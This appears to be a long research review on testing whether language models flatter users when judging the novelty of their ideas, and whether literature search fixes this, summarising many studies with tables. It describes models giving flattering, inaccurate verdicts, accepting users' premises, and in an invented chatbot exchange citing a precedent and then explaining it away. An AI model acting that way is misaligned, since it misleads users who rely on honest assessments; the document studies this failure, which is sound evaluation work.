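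Even small prompt changes unrelated to the user can change a model's verdicts. In one comparison by Sternlicht and colleagues, a rewording changed a judge's choice on more than half of the pairs of ideas. An evaluator who adds "this is my idea" and sees the verdicts change might therefore be measuring this instability rather than flattery. Batzner and colleagues raise this objection to several common sycophancy tests, which they can't distinguish from ordinary robustness tests.

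A third framing could serve as a control by adding a sentence of the same length that has no bearing on ownership, such as "this idea is one paragraph long". If that changes the verdicts as much as "my idea" does, the change isn't due to flattery. The evaluator should also write five or six versions of each framing and spread them evenly over the ideas. *SyPS* (2026) found that a model can be highly sycophantic under a neutral prompt and hardly react to changes in wording, or the other way round, so one version of the prompt can't measure both properties.

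The versions should stay close to a plain statement of ownership. In the study by Seo and colleagues, "we think the answer is X", which presents a wrong answer as shared by the user and the model, lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points. The next strongest wording, which attributed the answer to an unnamed expert, lowered it by 16. Users' claims about their own expertise made little difference. The study used factual questions and open models, so the figures won't carry over exactly, but a test that used "our idea" could easily measure more flattery than one that used "my idea".

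Some models also prefer a particular answer word. If the question is always "Is this idea new?", a preference for "yes" looks like a reluctance to say "not new". Dong and colleagues dealt with this by also asking their questions in reverse, so that "no" meant what "yes" had meant before. Here the reversed question would be "Has somebody already published this idea?" A preference for "yes" raises c under the first wording and lowers it under the second by about the same amount, so the average of the two values is the real criterion and half the difference is the preference. If c is 0.9 for the first question and 0.3 for the second, the criterion is 0.6 and the preference for "yes" is 0.3. In their study, a preference for "no" explained most of the apparent caution of four of the 16 models tested this way, while the other twelve were still cautious after this correction.

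The prompt also shouldn't mention how many of the ideas are old. Laubrock found that most models trained as assistants shift their answers further than the stated proportion justifies. The evaluator should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, because two releases of Mistral-Small-24B fell on opposite sides of neutral in tests by Dong and colleagues.

The order in which options appear can matter as much as who holds them. The clearest evidence comes from a January 2026 paper in which Ben Natan and Tsur presented four models with bets between two people on 100 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They asked each version of a bet 50 times. When both bettors were friends of the user, Gemini and Mistral favoured the bettor mentioned second, by about 7 and 3 percentage points respectively. Claude and GPT-4o showed no significant preference.

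Then they made the user one of the bettors. The table shows how often each model declared the user the winner, in per cent.

| Bet | Claude | Mistral | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, mentioned first | 81.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| User right, mentioned last | 83.9 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 99.0 |
| User wrong, mentioned first | 2.0 | 4.9 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| User wrong, mentioned last | 4.8 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
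| Average | 43.1 | 45.3 | 53.0 | 56.1 |

The user is right in half of the bets, so an unbiased model would pick the user 50% of the time on average. Gemini and GPT-4o leaned towards the user, and all four models picked the user more often when the user's claim came last. When the user was wrong, moving their claim from first to last nearly doubled how often Gemini picked them. If the test had always put the user's claim last, that increase would have looked like flattery.

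In a novelty test, the evaluator should offer "new" and "not new" in both orders, equally often in every condition. The sentence about ownership should appear in the same place as the neutral sentence it replaces. If "my idea" always came just before the question while the neutral wording opened the prompt, position and ownership would change together.

More surprisingly, Claude and Mistral tended to side with the friend. Ben Natan and Tsur suspect that the models overcompensate when siding with the user would make somebody else lose the bet. The tendency disappeared when the researchers dropped the bet and had the user ask "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?"

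A common test compares a model's judgments of "my idea" and "a friend's idea", much like the attribution test in syco-bench. A gap between the two could mean that the model is generous to the user, harsh to the friend, or both. The gap could also understate flattery if the model takes extra care to be fair to the absent friend. The baseline should therefore be an idea presented without an owner, and the friend's idea can be added as an optional third condition. Suppose the model says "not new" to 65% of published ideas when they are presented as the user's, 85% when they are presented as nobody's, and 95% when they are presented as a friend's. Flattery then accounts for 20 of the 30 points between user and friend, and harshness towards the friend accounts for the other 10.

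## What retrieval repairs, and where it fails

If a model calls an old idea new because it never saw the earlier paper, the obvious remedy is to find that paper and show it to the model. In Gupta and Pruthi's test with disguised copies of papers, a search raised one model's detection rate from almost nothing to about half. But in other tests, judges did about as well without a search, and some did worse with one. No user had a stake in any of these verdicts, so flattery can't explain why the results differ.

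### From an idea to a verdict

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) introduced the Idea Novelty Checker, a typical retrieval pipeline. If the doctoral student submitted the method for spotting mislabelled data, the pipeline would process it in five steps.

1. A language model turns the idea into search queries, using keywords and titles that a paper on the subject might have.
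2. The system sends the queries to Semantic Scholar and also searches for passages that resemble the whole idea. If the student names papers that inspired the idea, it adds similar ones.
3. A program converts the idea and each candidate paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It keeps the 100 papers closest to the idea.
4. A language model reranks these papers by how well they match the idea's application area, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. Papers that match on all four come first, and the top ten go on.
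5. A language model compares the idea with the ten titles and abstracts, guided by 15 examples that experts have labelled. It answers "novel" or "not novel" and gives its reasons.

Reranking can't recover a source that the first two steps miss. They could miss the forum post, which Semantic Scholar probably doesn't index.

The last step also uses a generous definition of novelty. An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, so a known method with a new way of testing it would pass.

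*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment* reports about 13% higher agreement with experts than the best rival, the novelty prompt of Si and colleagues. That is the relative difference between Cohen's kappa values of 0.59 and 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The test contained only 32 ideas, so the two checkers' accuracies of 81% and 78% correspond to 26 and 25 correct verdicts, a difference of one.

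Every prompt in that comparison received the same ten papers, so it doesn't test the search. The experts who labelled the test ideas had also labelled the checker's examples, which gave the checker a further advantage. The AI Scientist's prompt had the lowest kappa, 0.05, but it produced no decision on 18 of the 32 ideas, and those were counted as "not novel".

A separate experiment did vary the search, by running the pipeline with parts removed on 58 ideas. All 58 were old, and 45 came from published papers on language processing.

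| Version of the pipeline | Ideas called "not novel", out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52 |
| Reranking by general relevance instead of the four facets | 8 |
| Embeddings only, no reranking | 6 |
| Passage search only | 5 |
| Keyword search only | 3 |

Reranking by general relevance kept about eight of the complete pipeline's ten papers, but correct verdicts fell from 52 to 8. That would make sense if the verdict usually depends on one paper and the general ranking tends to leave it out. But the effect is very large for a change of two papers in ten, and somebody should repeat the experiment. Every idea tested was old, so the experiment also can't show how often the complete pipeline would reject a new one.

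### Planting a copy in the collection

Liu and Zhai controlled everything a system could search. They took 1,000 AI papers, 100 from each of ten research topics, and gave each a collection of one or two thousand earlier papers. They added a copy of the judged paper to the collection and checked whether its novelty score fell. In other versions, they added a paraphrase instead, or split the paper into about seven claims, reworded the claims and attached them to the abstracts of different papers in the collection.

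An exact copy should be the easiest precedent to find and recognise. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the score fell. A score that moved at random would fall half the time, and an unchanged score counts as a failure.

| System | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance to the nearest paper | 100 | 99 | 66 |
| Keyword overlap | 100 | 60 | 2 |
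| NovaScore, which compares claims | 73 | 49 | 43 |
| AI Scientist judge | 70 | 73 | 50 |
| RAG-Novelty | 28 | 26 | 24 |

The AI Scientist judge's 70% is only 20 points better than chance, and in the other 30% of cases its score rose after the copy was added to the collection. Liu and Zhai measured the probability that the underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, would answer "novel", so a slight drop counted as a success even if the verdict stayed the same. The 70% is therefore not the share of copies the judge caught. The judge's score does depend on the papers it gets. When papers from a distant field replaced the collection, the score rose in 89% of cases, as it should. But the judge was no better than chance at detecting scattered claims.

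RAG-Novelty's score stayed the same for 53% of the exact copies and rose for 19%.

The best result came from OpenNovelty, a system that compares each of a paper's contributions with candidate papers and writes an assessment citing its evidence. It gives no score, so Liu and Zhai checked whether it identified the planted work as prior work. On 50 papers about drug discovery and 50 about code generation, it identified all the exact copies, 96–100% of the paraphrases and 76–78% of the scattered claims. It produced no false positives on 99 controls, whose collections contained nothing planted.

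The absence of false alarms may mean little, because a check for a planted copy can hardly find one where there is none. The share of contributions that OpenNovelty marked as refuted by earlier work is more useful. It was 12% for the controls and 98–99% after an exact copy was planted. Some of the 12% may be correct, since real papers are rarely new in every respect.

The gap between OpenNovelty's 100% and the AI Scientist judge's 70% can't all be due to how they compare papers. The two figures measure different things, and OpenNovelty ran on a newer model, GPT-5 mini. It also used about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per paper.

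Tests like these need a control, because a paper's rank can drop for reasons other than the model's sensitivity to prior work. Si and colleagues rank papers in a tournament in which a model repeatedly guesses which of two papers a conference accepted. The original code-generation paper dropped in rank 71% of the time when a copy of it was added to the tournament, and 73% of the time when an unrelated paper was added instead.

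Real precedents are harder to detect than copies. Liu and Zhai gathered 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper to the collection lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases. The score depends only on the closest match, so it doesn't change when the named paper ranks lower. The named paper's median rank among the closest matches was eighth, so a list of ten would have included it more often than not.

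### A novelty score that hardly uses the search

*Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications* (Lin, Peng and Fang, 2024) introduced RAG-Novelty. Planted copies have so little effect on it because the system retrieves similar abstracts but doesn't show their text to the judge. The prompt gives the judge the title and abstract of the paper under review, plus the average date and average similarity of the retrieved papers, so a copy can only slightly shift those two averages.

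Lin and colleagues tested the system on SchNovel, a benchmark of 15,000 pairs of papers from six fields. In each pair, the paper published later counts as more novel. By that rule, the student's proposal would count as more novel than the three-year-old forum post that already contains it.

RAG-Novelty chose the later paper in 72% of computer science pairs, compared with 66% for the best method without retrieval. The advantage was 13 points in quantitative finance and one point in mathematics. But the judge's prompt includes the claim that a later average date among the retrieved papers suggests greater novelty, and recent papers tend to resemble other recent papers. The dates probably help the judge guess which paper is newer, and the newer paper is always the correct answer on SchNovel.

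RAG-Novelty also agrees well with human reviewers, which seems to be better evidence. Liu and Zhai took papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty separately. For each kind of novelty, they chose the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring papers on which reviewers agreed. RAG-Novelty's scores correlated with the reviewers' at 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty, while no other system's correlation was above 0.18.

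They then gave the judge each paper with the search summary of a different, randomly chosen paper. The correlations barely changed, at 0.68 and 0.58, so the agreement came from the judge's reading of the title and abstract.

The judge was probably responding to general quality. Among these papers, a high or low novelty score matched the conference's accept-or-reject decision in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty. RAG-Novelty's own score also predicted the decision, ranking a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 83% of the time.

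When Liu and Zhai looked only at accepted papers, the correlation with reviewers' novelty scores disappeared. But 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-novelty group, which weakens this evidence because it left hardly any variation to detect. Reviewers may well have judged novelty and quality separately and found that the two were correlated. In either case, a checker can agree with reviewers without comparing a paper with any other work.

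### Six judges with and without related work

Sternlicht and colleagues tested retrieval on six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. One set of ideas consisted of 154 ICLR 2026 submissions whose originality reviewers had praised and 145 whose originality they had disputed. The other set replaced the disputed submissions with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which generated each one from only the name of a research area, without access to the literature. Some prompts asked for a yes-or-no verdict on one idea, and others asked the judge to choose between two.

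The judges were so sensitive to wording that any effect of retrieval is hard to interpret. In the comparison where a rewording changed more than half of a judge's choices, one prompt said that conference reviewers had judged one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. The other prompt asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with one generated idea, GPT-5.4 was right 94% of the time with the first wording and 41% with the second. Because the two wordings so often led to different answers, at least one of them must often have led to a wrong answer, whether or not the labels are correct.

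In the retrieval test, a model wrote five search queries about each idea's main contributions, and the judge received the best abstract for each query. The table shows macro-F1 for yes-or-no verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge | ICLR papers, no search | ICLR papers, five abstracts | With generated ideas, no search | With generated ideas, five abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
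| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 64.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 72.6 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant, all gains of five or six points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell slightly on the set with generated ideas, from 69.1 to 67.6. The largest gain anywhere was 16 points, for Opus 4.5 when it chose between two ideas, though about a third of that came from declaring fewer ties. When other models generated the ideas, retrieval significantly lowered some judges' scores.

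Macro-F1 doesn't show which verdicts changed, but we can work out GPT-5.4's answers from the separate scores that Sternlicht and colleagues also report for novel and non-novel ideas.

| GPT-5.4 | Novel ideas called novel | Other ideas called not novel |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR papers, no search | 69 of 154 | 135 of 145 |
| ICLR papers, five abstracts | 87 of 154 | 132 of 145 |
| With generated ideas, no search | 70 of 154 | 154 of 154 |
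| With generated ideas, five abstracts | 81 of 154 | 146 of 154 |

GPT-5.4 was too strict without the abstracts, and adding them made it more willing to call ideas novel. That raised its macro-F1, but it rejected slightly fewer of the unoriginal ideas, when someone using search to prevent inflated verdicts would want it to reject more. On the ICLR papers, lowering the model's reasoning effort gave the same scores as adding the abstracts.

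### Two ways the abstracts misled the judge

On the set with generated ideas, retrieval turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts into wrong ones. The counts above imply that it also corrected 25 wrong verdicts, all on novel papers that the judge had rejected. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten of the 22 failures, choosing cases where three repeated runs agreed both with and without the abstracts.

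In five of them, papers on the parts of an idea made a new combination look old. One was the combination of tree-sliced Wasserstein and Sobolev distances, two existing ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions, which the judge dismissed after receiving a paper on each. In another, the judge dismissed a study of how snowballing mistakes spread among several models because of one paper on how a single model's mistakes snowball.

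In the other five cases, the judge relied on an incomplete set of papers instead of its memory. One generated idea, ChemoSense, was to learn representations of taste and smell from images, language, audio and molecular structure. Without a search, GPT-5.4 dismissed it as a mix of known components. GPT-5.4 then received five papers on topics such as predicting smells from molecules and matching recipes to pictures, and concluded that the idea was novel because none of them covered all of it. The prompt probably encouraged this, because it asked about originality "in relation to the provided related work".

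The doctoral student faces this risk. A model that vaguely recalls such methods may at first question the idea's novelty, then stop questioning it when none of the five loosely related papers matches.

The ChemoSense label is questionable, though. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that generated ideas were not novel, and nobody named an earlier paper that contained this idea. The judge may have been right that no one had proposed it and wrong only by the standards of a top conference. Both kinds of error appear in a small sample from a single judge, so we don't know how common either is.

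### Longer searches and specialised checkers

A judge that could search beyond five abstracts still did not score highest. Sternlicht and colleagues built it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the other six, and gave it unlimited searches of a large preprint server. On the set with generated ideas it reached a macro-F1 of 0.78, at about ten times the cost. Opus 4.6 with five abstracts scored 11 points higher, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as the searching judge.

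This shows that an unlimited search doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The comparison didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol without a search, so it can't show whether searching helped that model. The judge could only use papers from before March 2025, about six months before the submission deadline. This cutoff kept it from finding the submissions, but also excluded the most recent competing work.

Specialised checkers did worse. Sternlicht and colleagues ran the Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist judge on GPT-5.4 and compared them with a plain prompt without search. The table gives their results on the ICLR papers, with sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) calculated from the published scores.

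| Checker | Disputed papers called "not novel" | Novel papers called "not novel" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea Novelty Checker | 22% | 6% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| AI Scientist judge | 94% | 82% | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Plain prompt, no search | 92% | 56% | 1.3 | −0.8 |

The two specialised checkers are about equally poor at telling the groups apart, with standard errors of about 0.2. The Idea Novelty Checker calls nearly everything novel, as we might expect from its generous definition, while the AI Scientist judge rejects nearly everything. On Opus 4.6, both checkers also did worse than the plain prompt, and the AI Scientist judge cost up to 32 times as much as the cheapest version of that prompt.

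### What counts as a right answer

The labels in these comparisons may favour judges that don't search for prior work. The novel papers also had top ratings and the disputed ones poor ratings, so a judge that recognises good papers could do well without knowing any prior work, much as RAG-Novelty did on the older ICLR data. Sternlicht and colleagues reduced this problem by also requiring reviewers to comment on originality and by removing experimental results from the abstracts, but a judge can still recognise a well-conceived paper from the rest of its abstract.

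The labels for the generated ideas rest on the assumption that a simple prompt to an older model won't produce anything as original as a top conference paper. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a person. Opus 4.6 had misjudged 25 of these pairs, and those 25 were the most likely to contradict the assumption. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and called none of the generated ideas novel. This supports the assumption, but it is one person's judgment, made in about ten minutes per pair and under the same strict instructions given to the judges.

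### Which designs gain from a search

The good and bad results mostly concern different questions. To recognize a disguised copy, a judge mostly needs to find the one document it was copied from, but there may be no single document that shows whether an idea is original enough for a conference. The Idea Novelty Checker rejected 52 of 58 old ideas, most of which came straight from published papers, but only 32 of the 145 ICLR papers whose originality reviewers disputed. The two tests used different models, which may explain some of the gap.

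A single novelty score combines what the papers contain with an opinion about how much novelty is enough, and adding papers can change either one. A checker that assesses each claim can keep the two separate and cite papers for the reader to check. For the idea about probability distributions, it could cite one paper for each component and report that it found none for the combination. For ChemoSense, it could report that the five papers covered parts of the proposal, without treating the lack of a full match as proof of novelty.

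*Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each contribution with the most similar earlier work and cites its evidence. On 182 ICLR 2025 submissions, the system's conclusions agreed with the reviewers' in 75.3% of cases, while reviewers of the same paper agreed with each other in 62.8%. Replacing a naive prompt with one that required this structured comparison raised agreement with reviewers from 24.7% to 71.5%, and the remaining steps added about four points.

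The evidence is weaker than those numbers suggest because Afzal and colleagues designed the prompt using the same 182 papers, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the assessments and scored their agreement with the reviewers. The system was also still lenient, being more positive than the reviewers in 16.3% of cases and more negative in 3.0%. Judges on RINoBench were also lenient when they could see the papers.

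Comparing claims doesn't guarantee success either. NovaScore also compares claims, but its score fell for only 73% of exact copies and 49% of paraphrases. It ran on a small model with minimal reasoning, and it reduces its comparisons to one number, so we can't tell which of these limited its performance.

On balance, a search helps most when the idea may have an exact precedent and the judge can read the retrieved text and must name a paper for each claim it calls old. Giving a strong judge a handful of abstracts and asking for one overall verdict helps little. For finding copies, a plain embedding comparison takes little compute and is hard to outperform, so a sensible design might use one to pick candidate papers and a language model to compare the claims.

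Even a well-designed system depends on where its candidate papers come from. The system by Afzal and colleagues starts with the papers that a submission cites and adds others from a keyword search. Without the citations, only about a third of its ten top-ranked papers stayed the same. Our student, who has an idea but no bibliography yet, would have to rely on the keyword search.

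## Why retrieved papers do not stop flattery

Researchers tested retrieval on verdicts in which nobody had a stake, so those tests can't show how search affects flattery. Suppose the doctoral student returns, still hoping that the method for spotting mislabelled data is new, and the chatbot can now search. Flattery can still change what the chatbot says about the papers it finds. In the formula 1 − r × m × (1 − w), a better search raises r but doesn't necessarily lower w, so the chatbot can cite the right source and still give the answer the student wants.

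In practice, the problems of flattery and missing prior work overlap, because a chatbot that searches for papers also chooses the queries and decides when to stop, and flattery can influence both choices.

### Where flattery can act during a search

A search that uses the student's own terms can miss a precedent even without flattery, but this is more likely if the chatbot accepts the student's claim of novelty and never tries the standard term. Models readily accept premises. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' replies to requests for personal advice with replies from people. The models accepted the asker's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people.

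Stopping a search early is a particular danger with novelty because finding nothing supports the answer the student hopes for, that the idea is new, whereas with most questions it would leave the model without an answer. Early results can also influence the rest of a search. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, describe how an agent that finds a supporting document may issue similar queries, open more documents that agree, and stop before it finds any that don't. They had two open models search the same studies in different orders. Listing the supporting studies first, instead of the opposing ones, changed the average evidence score of the studies the models read by 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test had no user hoping for a particular answer, so it measured the effect of early results rather than flattery, but a user's hopes could influence a search in a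 similar way.

If the search finds a close precedent, the chatbot can still stress small differences. Any two descriptions of the same method differ in their data, notation or settings, so the chatbot can list these differences without saying anything false.

The chatbot can also redefine the contribution. If a retrieved paper already contains the method, the chatbot can say that the contribution is applying the method to medical scans. If another paper has done that, the chatbot can say that the contribution is using scans labelled by several doctors. If it describes the idea narrowly enough, no paper will match. A good reviewer also looks for the part of an idea that is still new, but tells the student that the original claim of novelty has failed.

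### A precedent found and explained away

In an invented exchange, a student tells a chatbot that they have a new way to find mislabelled examples. The method trains a model, records its error on each example after every pass over the data, and flags the examples with the highest average error. The chatbot searches the web and finds the three-year-old forum post, which describes the same steps. It cites the post correctly but calls it "a related heuristic" and says the student's method is novel because it "follows the full error trajectory". The student points out that the method only uses the average. The chatbot agrees, then says the method is novel because it is applied to medical scans, which the student had mentioned in passing.

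Every citation in this exchange is correct, but the steps of the two methods match one to one, so the method has an exact precedent. A sound answer would include both that precedent and the possibility that applying the method to medical scans is new.

The exchange alone doesn't prove flattery, because lenient grading could produce the same answer. It did in the tests by Schopf and colleagues, where there was no user to please.

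### Why a citation might make flattery harder

There are good reasons to think search still reduces flattery. Without sources, a chatbot can call an idea new and leave the student nothing to check. Once it links to the forum post, anyone who opens the link can compare the steps in a few minutes. A human rater or a grading model can do the same during training, so the developer can penalise a flattering answer. Models also seem to flatter most when they are uncertain, and a clear precedent reduces that uncertainty.

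Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a claim that a wrong option was right. The models followed this claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible source than when it came from the user. In another test, the user and a source backed different wrong options. Models that changed their answer sided more often with the more trustworthy source, in many cases by a large margin. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is partly ordinary updating on whatever the prompt contains, with too much weight on the user's word. If so, a retrieved paper should often influence a model's answer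 more than a student's hopes do.

But in that experiment, the model could read the right option directly in the sources. A three-year-old post can't include a statement that the student's idea is old, so the model has to compare the two itself, and flattery can influence that comparison. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that deference on facts shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback on a user's work, and a novelty verdict involves both. A citation exposes a flattering verdict only if somebody opens the link, which a student who has just read good news may not do. Having to cite a source probably discourages the model from flatly claiming that nothing similar exists, but it does much less to stop the model from citing the precedent and explaining it away.

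### Experiments with evidence and a user's opinion

No published study seems to have crossed ownership with retrieval for novelty verdicts. The closest experiments concern factual questions.

Xiao and Yu (2026) built 200 small fictional worlds for an experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. Each world had a question, a known answer and about two dozen short documents, some supporting the right answer and some a wrong one. The models could search and open documents up to eight times in total. In one condition the user asked only the question, and in the other the user also gave a wrong guess, admitted being unsure and asked the model to check.

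The table shows the six models that became less accurate. The first three columns give the change due to the guess, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of cases in which a model opened a document that contradicted the guess and still gave a wrong answer that named it.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Drop in finding a document against the guess | Drop in opening one | Still followed the guess after opening one |
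|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

The user's guess had no detectable effect on three larger Claude models, so search doesn't leave every model open to this error. In the two GPT models, the guess mostly interfered with the search, so a tester who handed them the right document would miss this failure. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku usually found and opened the evidence but often gave the user's answer anyway.

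The search engine matched keywords, so a model that searched for the guessed name would automatically get documents about that name. Xiao and Yu also can't separate flattery from confirmation bias or trust in the user. Every condition included search, so the experiment doesn't show whether searching made the guess more or less harmful.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which evidence was supplied directly. Four small open models answered factual and mathematical questions and then received a follow-up. If the first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" The models gave up between 17% and 74% of their right answers, depending on the model. If the first answer was wrong, a reference note supported the right one, and the models corrected 54% to 64% of their errors. They corrected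 only 40% to 56% when the same note began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim.

The last result is evidence against flattery, since the same text persuaded the models less when it came from the user, though this may be because "I think" signalled doubt. It also supports the idea that a source influences models more than a user does. But Ma and colleagues never tested the note and the pressure together, so we can't tell whether a model that had the evidence would have resisted the pressure.

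### The same two answers, in a chat and side by side

An earlier experiment gives the clearest evidence that presentation matters when the information stays the same. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) selected multiple-choice questions from five datasets on which one of eight models disagreed with another. They showed the first model the other model's answer and reasoning either as the user's follow-up in the conversation or side by side with its own answer, where it was asked to choose the more accurate one. They also tried follow-ups that gave the opposing answer without reasoning.

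| How the opposing answer arrived | Adopted overall | Adopted when the model's own answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 43.6% | about 31% |
| User's follow-up, with reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| User's follow-up, formal, answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| User's follow-up, "The answer should be C" | 84.5% | 75.7% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often in the conversation than side by side, and GPT-4o mini did the reverse. The model had the same training, the same question and the same two arguments in both cases, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference. (*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) rules out ignorance in another way, by analysing only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.)

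Flattery may not explain the whole difference. The conversation also puts the opposing answer last, a request to reconsider hints that something is wrong, and the model may take "The answer should be C" as an instruction. The comparison still shows that a model can have everything it needs for the better answer and move away from it because of how the other answer is presented.

Kim and Khashabi also noticed in the conversation logs that when the models gave in, they seldom apologised and instead "warp or discard their original reasoning to match user rebuttal". The chatbot does much the same with the forum post after the student objects.

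### Hiding the owner, or using a separate judge

The simplest remedy is to leave out both "my idea" and any hope or claim that the idea is new. "A colleague thinks this is new" still contains the claim, and Shapira and colleagues found that models also follow unsupported claims from third parties, though less often than the user's. *BASIL* offers a way to separate the effect of stating an opinion from the effect of attributing it to the user, by comparing prompts with no opinion, someone else's opinion and the user's opinion. Removing the student's credentials would probably achieve little. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and the user's stated expertise changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 points.

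Starting a new conversation also doesn't hide whose idea it is if the assistant keeps a profile of the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), such a profile significantly affected Claude Sonnet 4's sycophancy, but raw past conversations did not.

A separate judge that never sees the conversation deals with more of the problem, because it has no user to please. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, side-by-side comparison also gave the best balance between fixing wrong answers and keeping right ones, and they recommend moving such questions to a new session. But the benefit depends on what the judge receives. A summary written by the chatbot carries over its narrowed version of the contribution, and a judge that relies on the chatbot's search results will miss the forum post if the chatbot did. So the judge needs the student's original description and its own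 search, and even then it may grade leniently.

### Asking for criticism

Telling a model not to flatter is unreliable. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested this on contested yes-or-no questions, with remarks that nudged the model towards one answer or the other. The instruction "Do not be sycophantic" helped some models only partly and made others worse. A longer prompt worked better, using ten worked examples to teach the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. When the remarks expressed certainty, Claude Opus had been about 25 times as likely to say "yes" when nudged towards it as when nudged away, and the longer prompt reduced this ratio to about 1.05. But the same prompt made Claude Haiku, which already leaned against the user, lean further. On novelty questions, a model that does this could wrongly tell users who hope their ideas are new that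 someone has already published them.

Telling the judge to be harsh has the same weakness, because it may only lower the judge's threshold for saying "not new". Suppose a judge says "not new" to 50% of old ideas and 16% of new ones. If the harsh prompt lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, the figures become 84% and 50%. The judge catches 34 more of every hundred old ideas and wrongly rejects 34 more of every hundred new ones, without getting any better at telling them apart.

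Harshness does change how often each verdict is right. If half of the ideas are old, "new" is right 76% of the time instead of 63%, while "not new" is right 63% of the time instead of 76%. So the student could put somewhat more trust in praise from a harsh judge, but shouldn't abandon the project because of a rejection that names no precedent.

*GraphEval* (2025) illustrates that positive or negative wording can drastically change a model's evaluation of the same idea. Sternlicht and colleagues' prompt included a warning against trivial contributions, a milder form of "be harsh". The warning helped some judges and hurt others.

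A prompt can also ask a model to look for evidence instead of asking it to be harsh. Xiao and Yu told models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. When the user guessed wrong, this raised accuracy by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Asking for evidence is the better request, but a model can follow it and still explain away what it finds.

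### Changing the training

Training models to resist pressure from users could also make them less likely to correct their own mistakes. A chatbot that calls an idea new from memory needs to revise that answer if a search then finds an earlier forum post describing the idea.

Training small models to resist pressure can also make them less likely to accept corrections. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, it gave in 32.9 points less often, but it also used a reference note to correct its errors 53.7 points less often. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training improved both abilities. Training for both goals together helped, but each of the four models still failed to improve on both in at least one of four datasets.

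Giving in to users and accepting correct answers from credible sources may partly share a mechanism. In each of two small models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights that most supported giving in to users. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from credible sources.

More selective training may partly avoid this drawback. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and another for staying faithful to the supplied context. Across five models, this reduced every kind of sycophancy they measured. It also lowered sycophancy by up to 17 points on a type of prompt absent from training.

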